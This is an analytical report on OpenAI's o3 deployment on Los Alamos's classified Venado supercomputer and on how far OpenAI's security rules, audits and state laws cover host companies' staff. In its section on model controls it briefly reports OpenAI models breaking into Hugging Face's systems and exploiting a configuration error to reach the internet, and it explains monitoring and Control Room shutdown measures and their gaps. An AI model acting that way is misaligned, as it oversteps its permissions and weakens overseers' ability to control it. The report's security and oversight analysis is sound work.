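The agreement to put a model on Venado followed on January 30, 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would "work with Microsoft" and deploy "o1 or another o-series model", part of its line of reasoning models, on the machine. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* also described both companies as deploying the model.

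Neither account explains Microsoft's role. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado with NVIDIA's chips, so the work did not need Microsoft's computers. Microsoft may have had to consent, because its contract with OpenAI at the time restricted where OpenAI could offer its API. In October 2025 the two companies added an exception for US national security customers. Microsoft may also have helped with software, since it had long run OpenAI's models on its own machines. The laboratory's announcements of January and August 2025 don't mention Microsoft, which suggests that its role at the site was small. There is no public evidence that Microsoft's staff can access the copy on Venado.

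### How the weights arrived

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, has the only detailed account of the delivery. It reports that in May 2025 OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. OpenAI had already released o3 to customers in April 2025.

The reporter, Joshua Keating, visited the laboratory in January 2026 and must have heard the story secondhand. In the article, he doesn't name a source for it or say whether OpenAI encrypted the drives, who had the key, or what became of the drives afterward. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes the passage on LessWrong, an online forum, where a commenter pointed out that most of the relevant information is probably classified and asked why anyone had told the public this much. The briefcases make a good story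 for both organizations, but carrying the file by hand is also a sensible way to get it onto a machine that will have no internet connection.

Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science program, said at a company event in December 2025 that "we've installed one of our frontier models" on Venado, according to the transcript of OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025). Given this statement and the delivery, the weights are almost certainly on the laboratory's own machine.

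Published accounts disagree about when Venado moved to the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on May 8, described the move as under way. When the laboratory announced on August 28 that the model was running, it wrote that Venado had moved "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August and says researchers had first used the system for many kinds of science.

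The date matters because OpenAI could have connected to the model remotely for as long as Venado was on an open network. The move may have taken from May until August, or Vox may have been describing the supercomputer, which had done unclassified research since 2024, rather than o3. o3 spent at most a few months on a machine connected to an open network.

### Which model, and what scientists do with it

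The laboratory's August announcement named the model as o3. NNSA (2025) published almost the same text on the same day but wrote "latest o-series reasoning models". NNSA may have wanted wording that would not go out of date, or the machine may have had more than one model. Vox also names o3, so it is reasonably certain that o3 was on the machine.

Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia type questions to the models from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

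In January 2025 OpenAI listed a broad set of purposes for the models, including new treatments for disease, protection of the power grid and basic physics. The move to a classified network narrowed these purposes. Los Alamos National Laboratory's August announcement gave two examples of the new work: studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats".

The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and has conducted none since, so the laboratories use records of those tests and computer simulations to check that aging weapons would still work. Mike Lang, who directs Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, also hopes to improve the weapons, and suggested to Vox that AI might help design a high explosive that is less likely to go off when dropped, or parts that are cheaper to make.

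### What isolation changes for OpenAI

Vox reports that the computers at Los Alamos have no connection to the wider internet. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published the terms on which Los Alamos keeps the weights, so most of what follows is inferred from that isolation.

Logging is still possible on Venado, but the laboratory would have to do it. A question about a weapon's design may itself be classified, in which case the laboratory can't send the log to OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could learn what people ask only by sending staff with security clearances to read the log, or by relying on whatever summary the laboratory could declassify. OpenAI also receives no prompts from Amazon's Bedrock service, but Amazon has published how it checks for abuse there. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has described any such checks on Venado.

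In January 2025, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear security work, along with consultations on AI safety from its researchers who hold clearances. The wording leaves unclear whether those researchers carry out the reviews or only give advice. Reviewing a use case means judging a project, such as a study of plutonium, rather than reading the thousands of prompts that follow. OpenAI also didn't explain whether it could veto a project.

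If users find a way around a model's trained refusals or the filters that screen its traffic, OpenAI can update its own service within hours. Updating the safeguards at Los Alamos would take longer, because someone has to carry in the new files and the laboratory has to accept them. This delay is less dangerous than it would be on a public service, since strangers can't send prompts to Venado.

OpenAI can't switch off the model from outside. It could have built in an expiry date, after which the inference software won't start, but an administrator who controls the machine's clock and software could probably bypass that. OpenAI's commercial leverage is stronger, because a laboratory that wants the next model has good reason to follow the terms for the current one.

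Deletion is the hardest to confirm. The laboratory could certify that it had erased the weights, or an OpenAI employee with a security clearance could watch the erasure. Neither would prove that no other copy existed, because large computing centers routinely copy files between storage systems and make backups. OpenAI could not easily take the drives away either, because federal rules generally treat a drive that has been in a classified computer as classified, whatever is on it, and the laboratory would normally keep or destroy it.

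Vox writes that data from past nuclear tests is "now training data for artificial intelligence", but does not specify which model. If the laboratory trained o3 further on that data, the new weights could reveal classified information. OpenAI would then have a commercial claim to weights that most of its employees could not legally see.

Isolation also makes the weights much harder to steal. A hacker on the internet has no path to them, and an insider has no fast connection over which to send them out, so someone would have to physically carry a copy out of the laboratory.

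### Clearances and company screening

Laboratory staff must administer the machine day to day because OpenAI can't do it remotely. The laboratory has not published how many of them can open the weights file. Encryption would not easily keep them out. Even confidential computing would need a key from outside the laboratory's control, and OpenAI's servers can't reach the laboratory's network to send one. OpenAI would have to install its own tamper-resistant device inside the laboratory or trust the laboratory with the key.

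These administrators have probably gone through much stricter vetting than most workers at a commercial data center. The Energy Department grants its own clearances, and the higher of its two levels, Q, allows access to the most sensitive nuclear weapons information. Investigators examine an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use, and interview people who know the applicant. Even people with a clearance can see only the information they need for their work.

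A private employer can check criminal records, past jobs and references, but it can't search intelligence files. The companies that run OpenAI's rented machines may do more than the minimum, but what they have published about OpenAI's sites doesn't describe their screening in detail. The table lists the usual differences.

| | Cleared worker on a classified system | Worker screened by a private company |
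|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The federal government | The employer or a firm it hires |
| Typical checks | Finances, foreign ties, crime, drug use, interviews with acquaintances | Criminal record, past jobs, references |
| Later checks | The government continues to monitor cleared people | Depends on the employer |
| Main legal threat | Prosecution for mishandling classified information | Dismissal, a lawsuit, or prosecution for stealing trade secrets |
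| Removing a drive | Subject to federal rules on classified media | Subject to company rules |

Clearances have failed before, as when Edward Snowden, who held one, copied secret files from the National Security Agency. They also exist to protect the government's secrets, whereas OpenAI's weights are a company's secret. A clearance investigation is a good test of whether someone might sell a file to a foreign power, but a poorer test of whether a scientist would bend a license condition to finish a project, for instance by copying the model to a second classified machine.

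OpenAI has not published how many of its researchers hold clearances or at what level. A clearance would let them discuss the work and perhaps enter the building, but it would not give them administrator access to the supercomputer.

### The Defense Department's classified networks

OpenAI chose a different arrangement for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. On February 27, 2026, the two agreed that the department could use OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, described a "cloud-only deployment" in which OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the safeguards around the model. These include small models called classifiers, which label prompts or answers as acceptable or not and which OpenAI can update. Cleared OpenAI engineers would help the department use the system,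 with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

A cloud for classified work is also normally cut off from the public internet, so OpenAI's engineers could not sign in to it from San Francisco. The company can supervise this system because it has people with security clearances working inside and a contract that puts it in charge of the safeguards. Isolation alone therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI appears to have so little control at Los Alamos. It could in principle have asked for a similar role there, and may have done so privately, but it has publicly mentioned only reviews and consultations.

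OpenAI presented the cloud as a safeguard in itself, writing that the design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its three red lines, which forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. By that reasoning, a copy that someone else runs is harder to police. OpenAI mainly contrasted the cloud with "edge devices", small computers in the field that might control a weapon. Venado is not one, and a nuclear laboratory that simulates aging warheads is unlikely to carry out mass surveillance. But OpenAI has not described any independent way to verify what happens on Venado.

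OpenAI's account of the defense agreement described plans, and the company wrote it while under heavy public criticism for signing. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but didn't name the cloud company. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, citing The New York Times, noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Microsoft was therefore the most likely host at first, and its cleared staff would have run the machines on which OpenAI's safeguards operated.

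Other government users get OpenAI's models for unclassified work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for a Defense Department platform with three million users. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that the chatbot was due to start in early July and to handle sensitive but unclassified work. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that in August OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise authorized by FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services.

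| Deployment | Type of work | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | Classified nuclear research | On-site copy at Los Alamos |
| Defense Department agreement of February 2026 | Classified defense work | A cloud that OpenAI has not named |
| GenAI.mil | Sensitive but unclassified defense work | Probably a government cloud |
| ChatGPT Enterprise for agencies | Government work | OpenAI's cloud service |

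### Whether the government's copies refuse less

The ordinary version of o3 would probably refuse to answer some questions that weapons scientists need to ask. OpenAI trains its public models to turn down requests for help with nuclear weapons and dangerous explosives, and Los Alamos works on both. OpenAI may have given the laboratory a version that refuses less, or instructions that tell the model who its users are. Or the scientists may ask only questions about physics and computer code that the ordinary version answers. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said which.

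In its February 2026 statement on defense work, OpenAI wrote that it remained "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security tasks. That doesn't rule out smaller changes. OpenAI was also defending a different agreement, nine months after the weights reached Los Alamos.

A contract document has since raised the same question about the Defense Department. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, September 2026) describes documents that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In one, an updated version of a 2025 contract worth up to $200 million, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number.

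OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Defense Department also denied that the two sides had agreed to it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the released papers marks them as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.

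The document is good evidence of what the Defense Department wanted, though only weak evidence of what it received. It doesn't concern Venado, but it suggests that a government customer with its own copy of a model might want to reduce refusals and could do so by retraining the model without asking OpenAI.

### Newer models and newer machines

No public announcement names a model later than o3 on Venado. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 18, 2025) mentions "advanced reasoning models" on the machine but doesn't name them. The laboratory may have installed newer models without announcing them. If it hasn't, its copy of o3 is now far behind OpenAI's best model, and a thief would gain much less from it than from the weights of GPT-6 Astra.

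The laboratories' scientists also use OpenAI's models outside Venado, which doesn't require OpenAI to hand over weights. At the December 2025 event, Weil told Brian Spears, who directs AI work at Livermore, that Spears had access to all of OpenAI's public models as well as the installed one. Scientists can therefore use current models over ordinary connections for unclassified work. On a single day in February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tried OpenAI's models and entered more than 20,000 prompts.

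The December 18 post announced a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the Energy Department to share information and explore joint work, including on the Genesis Mission, the department's program to speed up science with AI. Specific projects need further agreements, so the memorandum doesn't itself put model weights on any machine. By July 2026 the program had grown to $5 billion, and Los Alamos and Sandia were to lead 13 of its projects, according to Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*.

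Los Alamos is also getting two new supercomputers from HPE and NVIDIA. Mission will do only classified work, while Vision will do the kind of unclassified research that Venado can no longer do. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) expected both to be operating in 2027. Vox later reported a date of summer 2026, but that was probably too early, since in July NNSA (2026) still described both machines as planned. The laboratory's announcement doesn't mention OpenAI's models. Both machines will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, so OpenAI could ask for stronger confidential computing on Mission than it probably has on Venado. The problem of who controls the key would remain.

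The nuclear laboratories may not need on-site copies of newer OpenAI models. In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud, set up with Amazon Web Services, for secret information and Restricted Data, the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). Amazon has sold OpenAI's models on its commercial cloud since the spring. If it also offered them on NNSA's cloud, scientists could use newer models on classified problems without having weights delivered in briefcases again, and Amazon's cleared staff, rather than the laboratory's, might look after the weights.

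## What OpenAI's security documents say about other organizations' staff

OpenAI's security documents mostly leave out the engineers and technicians who work for the organizations that host its model weights. OpenAI has described what it would like hosts to do about their own employees, but its firm rules are for people who work for OpenAI. Its broadest promise, made in a paper on partnerships with foreign governments, may include hosts' employees, but OpenAI has no visible way to keep that promise on some of the systems that run its models.

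### What OpenAI wanted from its hosts

OpenAI addressed hosts' employees most directly in a May 2024 post, where it wrote that "unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians" must not be able to access the weights. It also called for "strong technical and operational controls" against risks from the infrastructure provider itself. OpenAI expected AI data centers to need fortification, round-the-clock monitoring and two-person rules, under which nobody does sensitive work alone. It also mentioned a ban on carrying storage devices in or out.

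OpenAI argued that AI infrastructure "must be audited" against security standards because developers need assurance that their intellectual property is safe with infrastructure providers.

OpenAI evidently understood that a host's staff could be a threat. But the post's "must" statements are goals that describe what a secure system would need, and nobody can hold OpenAI to them. The post doesn't describe what OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, then its main host, required of Microsoft's engineers.

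Ten months later, in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI said it was already working with partners on projects such as Stargate to adopt "industry-leading security practices". These included hardware-backed security and zero-trust design, in which systems check every request, even one from inside the network. OpenAI also said it partnered closely on physical safeguards wherever it was expanding its infrastructure. These statements are so general that a partner with good locks but poor control over its administrators might satisfy them. OpenAI didn't explain what a partner had to do before receiving any weights. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene three months later.

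OpenAI said that SpecterOps, a security company, was simulating attacks on its "corporate, cloud and production environments". Such tests can show what a thief could do with a stolen OpenAI account, but probably not what an Azure administrator could do, because cloud companies normally forbid customers' testers to attack the cloud company's own systems.

### Rules for people who work for OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's main policy for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When a model reaches the High level in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI "will require" the security practices listed in Appendix C.3.

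Most of these practices concern OpenAI's own workforce. "Employees must authenticate" with more than one factor, on devices that meet the company's security standards. OpenAI also limits each person's access to what their job requires. The appendix lists "physical and datacenter security" among several defensive layers but doesn't specify whom that layer should keep out. It also calls for "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers and software libraries".

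A cloud host is a third-party supplier, so the vetting rule should apply to Microsoft and Oracle as companies. But OpenAI listed it under software supply chains, in the same sentence as a rule about buying hardware and software from reputable sources, so it seems to have been thinking more of tampered products than of dishonest technicians. OpenAI could also vet a supplier without vetting its staff. For example, it could study Oracle's certificates and past incidents without learning which Oracle engineers can install firmware at Abilene.

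How binding the appendix is remains unclear. Its title calls the safeguards "illustrative", and its introduction says not to read them as a definitive list. But the main text requires controls that meet the "High standard (Appendix C.3)", so the appendix is probably a loose rule. The blogger ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the sections on safeguards generally gave no "level of assurance" and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism fits the data-center rule well, because OpenAI could meet a bare requirement for physical security with a fence and a guard.

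In the appendix, OpenAI also promises regular third-party audits and public summaries of their findings. OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse the leaders' decisions.

The April 2025 version of the framework still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it, but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the existing framework to rate Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

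The 2025 version has no security standard for Critical models. It commits OpenAI to halt development of any such model until it has specified a standard. OpenAI has since imposed stricter safeguards on Astra. The rewritten framework would be an obvious place to state whether the companies whose machines hold the weights must follow those safeguards.

OpenAI is more definite about personnel in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. It states that it screens and regularly trains its personnel, defined as "employees and contractors", and that it monitors for unusual activity. It also states that "access controls and inspections" protect the sites that host unreleased weights.

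The remark about inspections is the closest OpenAI comes in these documents to describing a safeguard already in place on a host's premises. But OpenAI doesn't say what the inspectors look for or whether they work for OpenAI, the host or an outside firm. An inspection of doors, cameras and visitor logs might reveal that technicians have too much freedom in a server hall, though it would reveal little about an administrator who signs in remotely.

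OpenAI has promised to publish any material change to this framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, so outsiders would at least notice if the framework began to mention hosts' employees. In a separate post on cyber resilience, OpenAI mentions "insider-risk programs" but doesn't say whose insiders they cover.

### The promise to partner countries

In its May 2025 paper on security for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight over all personnel with access" to its information systems, intellectual property and models. It adds, "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval."

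The phrase "all personnel" isn't limited to OpenAI's employees and very likely includes other organizations' staff. In a partner country, many of the workers near the weights would have another employer, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi, and a promise that left them out would not reassure anyone.

It is less clear whether the promise also applies in Texas. The paper is about foreign partnerships, but OpenAI writes in it that a security framework governs "every OpenAI model deployment", and the sentences about personnel have no geographic limit. However, OpenAI might sensibly apply stricter rules abroad, where a foreign government could pressure technicians.

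The words "direct approval" are also ambiguous. OpenAI might approve each person, or it might approve Microsoft as an "entity" and let Microsoft choose which of its engineers get access. Approving each person is feasible at a site that serves only OpenAI. It would be very awkward on an ordinary cloud, where large teams maintain systems that thousands of customers share, because Microsoft would have to consult OpenAI before reassigning an engineer. Approving the company is more realistic but is a much weaker control.

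Continuous oversight would be harder still, because OpenAI can't enter the AWS accounts that hold its models on Bedrock, read the logs there, or sign in to Venado. Unless Amazon and the laboratory report to it privately, OpenAI can't monitor their staff. OpenAI probably never meant the promise to apply to those systems.

The paper contains one safeguard that doesn't depend on the honesty of a host's staff. OpenAI commits to assessing the risks before each deployment of a new model, and it accepts that some models may be too dangerous for some environments. If OpenAI refuses to send weights to a site for this reason, nobody there has a copy to steal.

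### Controls on what models do

After one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI published several accounts of how it was improving security. The accounts deal mainly with what its models might do, rather than with protecting the models from people.

In August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing as the activity it watched. In November, it described its safeguards more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses. It paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

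The same month, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps. When a monitor finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests to run the model, the inference software checks whether it still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all these requests until the system is working again.

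Control Room might hinder a host's employee who tried to run a model through OpenAI's own research systems. It would not stop one who copied the weights, because that person would run them with other software that does not require Control Room's permission. Control Room also covers only research. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has said publicly that its services for outside customers have a more centralized design with its own means of taking a model offline. Those services are presumably OpenAI's own API and ChatGPT, not Bedrock or Azure.

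OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require "inference providers", meaning services that host and run AI models, to secure "the systems they control". This would make hosts legally responsible for their own security, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't regard contracts as enough for the industry as a whole. The proposal doesn't describe what OpenAI asks of its own hosts.

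Outsiders have begun to check some of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The four organizations may be able to confirm what OpenAI has written about monitoring. Checking how Microsoft or Oracle supervises administrators would require a separate review and those companies' cooperation.

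| Document | Whose staff it concerns | Wish, rule or fact | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure infrastructure post, May 2024 | Hosts' engineers and technicians | Wish | Nobody, because it sets goals |
| Post on security and partners, March 2025 | Partners in general | Fact, loosely worded | OpenAI and its partners |
| *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | OpenAI's employees; suppliers as companies | Rule, with "illustrative" contents | Auditors and OpenAI's board |
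| OpenAI for Countries paper, May 2025 | Everyone with access, perhaps only abroad | Promise | OpenAI; no outside check described |
| *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | OpenAI's employees and contractors; hosts' buildings | Fact | Auditors and, within limits, regulators |
| Containment and monitoring posts, August to November 2026 | Mainly models, not people | Facts and internal rules | The four assessors, for monitoring |

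### Whether "contractors" includes a host's employees

The argument that OpenAI's published rules cover hosts' staff sounds reasonable, but none of its steps is secure. It combines claims from several of these documents: OpenAI screens its contractors, a host's workers are contractors, OpenAI bars unauthorized people from its weights, and independent auditors confirm that its controls work.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "contractor" to explain "personnel", which usually means the people who work inside an organization. A contractor in that sense is a freelance engineer or agency worker with an OpenAI login and an OpenAI manager, rather than a company like Oracle that works for OpenAI under a contract. OpenAI could give freelancers and agency workers regular security training, as the framework describes, but it could hardly train every engineer who maintains Azure. OpenAI also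 has other words for hosts. It called them infrastructure providers in 2024, and the *Preparedness Framework* refers to suppliers.

A few people who work for hosts may still count as contractors. If Oracle assigned a technician full-time to OpenAI's machines and OpenAI gave that person an account, OpenAI might well screen them as one. It might do the same with any employees Microsoft has placed inside OpenAI under their partnership. Most administrators and technicians at a host would have no such account.

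### Access that OpenAI has authorized

Microsoft holds a license to OpenAI's models, and its engineers need the weights to run them on Foundry. A ban on unauthorized access doesn't stop those engineers from opening the weights for that work, because their access is authorized.

The concern with such an engineer is how they use the weights. They might retrain a copy to remove its refusals, or lend a copy to a team working on a rival model. Those acts might breach Microsoft's license, but a rule about access would not cover them. OpenAI would need limits on use and a way to detect violations.

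The *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to addressing other organizations' staff in its safeguards against malicious users than in its security rules. OpenAI can justify a deployment by showing that the people who get access can be trusted, which it calls "trust-based access". Its examples include identity checks, trusted customer relationships and different conditions for different users, including conditions for "releasing weights". Conditions that vary by user would also fit giving a selected partner a private copy, though OpenAI may have had publication in mind.

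To test whether this kind of trust is justified, the framework suggests widening access gradually and monitoring carefully for abuse. OpenAI can do that on its own API, but not by itself on Bedrock or Venado. When it decides whether to trust Amazon or Los Alamos with weights, it therefore has to rely more on the organization's reputation, vetting and contract than on what it observes itself.

### Weights that OpenAI has already released

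OpenAI limits its most specific protections to unreleased weights. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logging and inspections of hosting sites under the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights". A more general passage describes a security program for "critical assets, including model weights", without limiting it to unreleased weights, but it doesn't apply any of those measures to released models.

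OpenAI probably protects the weights of released models on its own service in much the same way, since a thief could use them to compete with it. But the models that Microsoft and Amazon run and sell are mostly released ones, and OpenAI had already released o3 when it delivered that model's weights to Los Alamos. Even if hosts' employees counted as contractors, the specific protections would not clearly extend to these copies.

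The limit makes commercial sense for an ordinary chatbot, because anyone can pay to use it. It makes less sense for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI sells only to customers it has vetted. The framework doesn't define "unreleased". If a model counts as released once its first approved customer can use it, GPT-6 Cyber fell outside the specific protections while most people couldn't buy it.

### What a SOC 2 audit covers

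OpenAI cites SOC 2 in both frameworks. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. OpenAI undergoes Type II audits, which test whether its controls worked over a period of months.

Most companies that get such audits run their services on another company's cloud. Auditing rules allow two ways to handle this. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the cloud company's relevant controls, which requires that company's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the report omits those controls and lists the ones the cloud company is assumed to have. Customers of large clouds nearly always use the carve-out method, because Microsoft and Amazon would not open their data centers to every customer's auditor. These customers read the cloud companies' own SOC 2 reports instead.

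The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't specify which method OpenAI's audits use, but they very probably use the carve-out method for the largest hosts. OpenAI's auditor would then check whether OpenAI reads its hosts' reports and follows up on any problems, but would not test whether an Azure administrator can open a weights file.

Microsoft's auditor might test something similar when reviewing how Microsoft restricts its staff's access to customer data. The auditor would usually check a sample of employees and requests, and would have no particular reason to pick OpenAI's storage. This kind of audit is even less suited to Bedrock, because it concentrates on customers' data and the weights there belong to a supplier.

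OpenAI's audit may leave out Oracle's controls at Abilene, and Oracle's audit may leave out those of Crusoe, whose workers maintain the buildings there. Anyone who wanted assurance about those workers would then need a report from Crusoe, if it has one that covers the site.

OpenAI also says its program follows ISO 27017, an international standard for cloud security. It advises cloud companies and their customers to agree on who is responsible for which controls. OpenAI has therefore probably agreed with its hosts on who should screen and supervise the hosts' staff, though outsiders can't see what they agreed.

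Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers and prospective customers who agree to keep them confidential. A large business customer of OpenAI could probably ask for the report and check which hosts it excludes, and whether it covers research clusters or only the products OpenAI sells. The public can't, so for most people the audits are evidence only that someone has checked OpenAI, not its hosts' administrators.

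### Supplier terms and the subprocessor list

Large companies commonly have standard security terms for their suppliers. These terms often require a supplier to run background checks, limit access to people who need it, report break-ins quickly and hold its subcontractors to the same duties. Such terms could bring a host's employees under OpenAI's rules without making them OpenAI's personnel.

OpenAI's general terms for suppliers would be much better evidence of coverage for a small software vendor than for Microsoft or Oracle. A large cloud company normally negotiates its own contract or insists on its own standard terms, so OpenAI's terms may not govern the sites that hold most of the weights. They would also be a poor fit for Los Alamos, which is a customer.

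OpenAI also keeps a list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle personal data for it when it serves business customers. European data protection law requires OpenAI to bind these companies by contract to the same data protection duties it owes its customers. If a cloud company is on the list because it runs inference, it very probably has OpenAI's weights on its machines, since it needs a model to answer prompts.

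The list therefore helps identify some of the hosts, but it contains little about how they guard the weights. The duties behind it protect the personal data in customers' prompts, so a host could fulfill all of them and still let too many administrators read the weights. The list would also omit a host that only trains models, because no customer prompts go there.

### How much of the gap contracts could fill

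The published documents don't establish that OpenAI's rules cover hosts' staff. For each kind of worker in this table, the missing protection would have to come from another source.

| Worker | Closest published statement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Azure administrator working beneath OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's 2024 goal about cloud engineers | Confirmation that anyone has met it |
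| Microsoft engineer who runs OpenAI's models on Foundry | OpenAI's promise of "direct approval" | Whether approving Microsoft approves its staff |
| Amazon engineer who maintains Bedrock | AWS's design that stops operators signing in | A rule from OpenAI for released weights |
| Crusoe technician at Abilene | OpenAI's mention of site inspections | Who inspects, and whether anyone screens the technician |
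| Los Alamos administrator | OpenAI's promise to review how the laboratory uses the models | A rule on who may open the file |

OpenAI could reasonably reply that its contracts with hosts probably address much of this. The companies' public summary of the Microsoft deal leaves out most of the contract, and cloud agreements of this size ordinarily include detailed security terms. OpenAI was worried about hosts' engineers in 2024, and it has since gained plenty of bargaining power by promising Oracle and other hosts enormous sums. It would be surprising if it had signed without asking how the hosts control their staff. The hosts also have a reason to be careful, since letting an employee steal OpenAI's weights would frighten their other customers.

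Technology may also fill some of the gap. In an advertisement for a hardware security architect, OpenAI describes a team that works on deploying key management and protected hardware, including confidential computing on GPUs. If the team succeeds, the wording of a screening rule will matter less. OpenAI doesn't say in the advertisement how much of its computing already has this protection.

A contract is still weaker than a control OpenAI operates itself, because it binds the host as a company and OpenAI must rely on that company to notice a dishonest employee and report the theft. At Abilene, Oracle would also have to bind Crusoe to the terms, and Crusoe might have to bind the firms it hires.

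OpenAI could also argue that publishing more would help attackers. That is true of some details, such as which building holds a particular model, how many people must approve access to it, or what triggers an alarm. OpenAI had good reason to leave the alarm triggers out of its June 2024 description of its Azure systems.

But an attacker would learn almost nothing if OpenAI said whether its screening rules apply to its hosts' employees, or that its SOC 2 audits carve out Microsoft. Two of its hosts, AWS and Oracle, have published far more about how they limit their own engineers' access to some of their systems. Both evidently decided that customers' confidence mattered more than whatever an attacker might gain.

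## What the law requires OpenAI to disclose about its hosts

Four sets of rules directly address the security of leading AI models, and none requires OpenAI to publish which companies have its weights or how those companies supervise their staff. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The European Union has its AI Act and a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law both take effect on January 1, 2027.

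### The clause on unreleased weights

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, like OpenAI, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

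The law doesn't define "external parties", but the phrase can easily include a host. An Oracle technician works for another company, so is external to OpenAI in the ordinary sense. Even if OpenAI argued that a technician assigned to its machines was internal, the clause would still apply, because it covers internal parties too. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, with no exception for rented machines.

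However, the clause only requires OpenAI to describe its approach, and a paragraph about encryption and approvals would probably be enough even if it never mentioned a cloud company. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the clause but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. A New York regulator would therefore have a better case against a framework that ignored the companies running the machines. Illinois uses California's milder wording, and its framework rules don't start until 2028.

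OpenAI is legally bound by what it chooses to write in its framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about following it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that inspections protect the sites hosting its unreleased weights, so the company would risk a penalty if nobody inspected them. Because each commitment is one more that OpenAI could break, its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague about hosts.

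The three states also leave "unreleased" undefined. It may describe the weights of a model that the developer has not yet offered to customers, or weights that the developer has not published. Under the second meaning, the clause covers GPT-6 Astra today, although anyone can pay to use that model. SB 53 elsewhere uses "release date" for the launch of a model, which favors the first meaning. But the California Legislature defined a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others and did not use it in this clause, which favors the second. The second meaning also suits the law's purpose better, since stolen weights are as dangerous after a launch as before it.

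### The European Code's security measures

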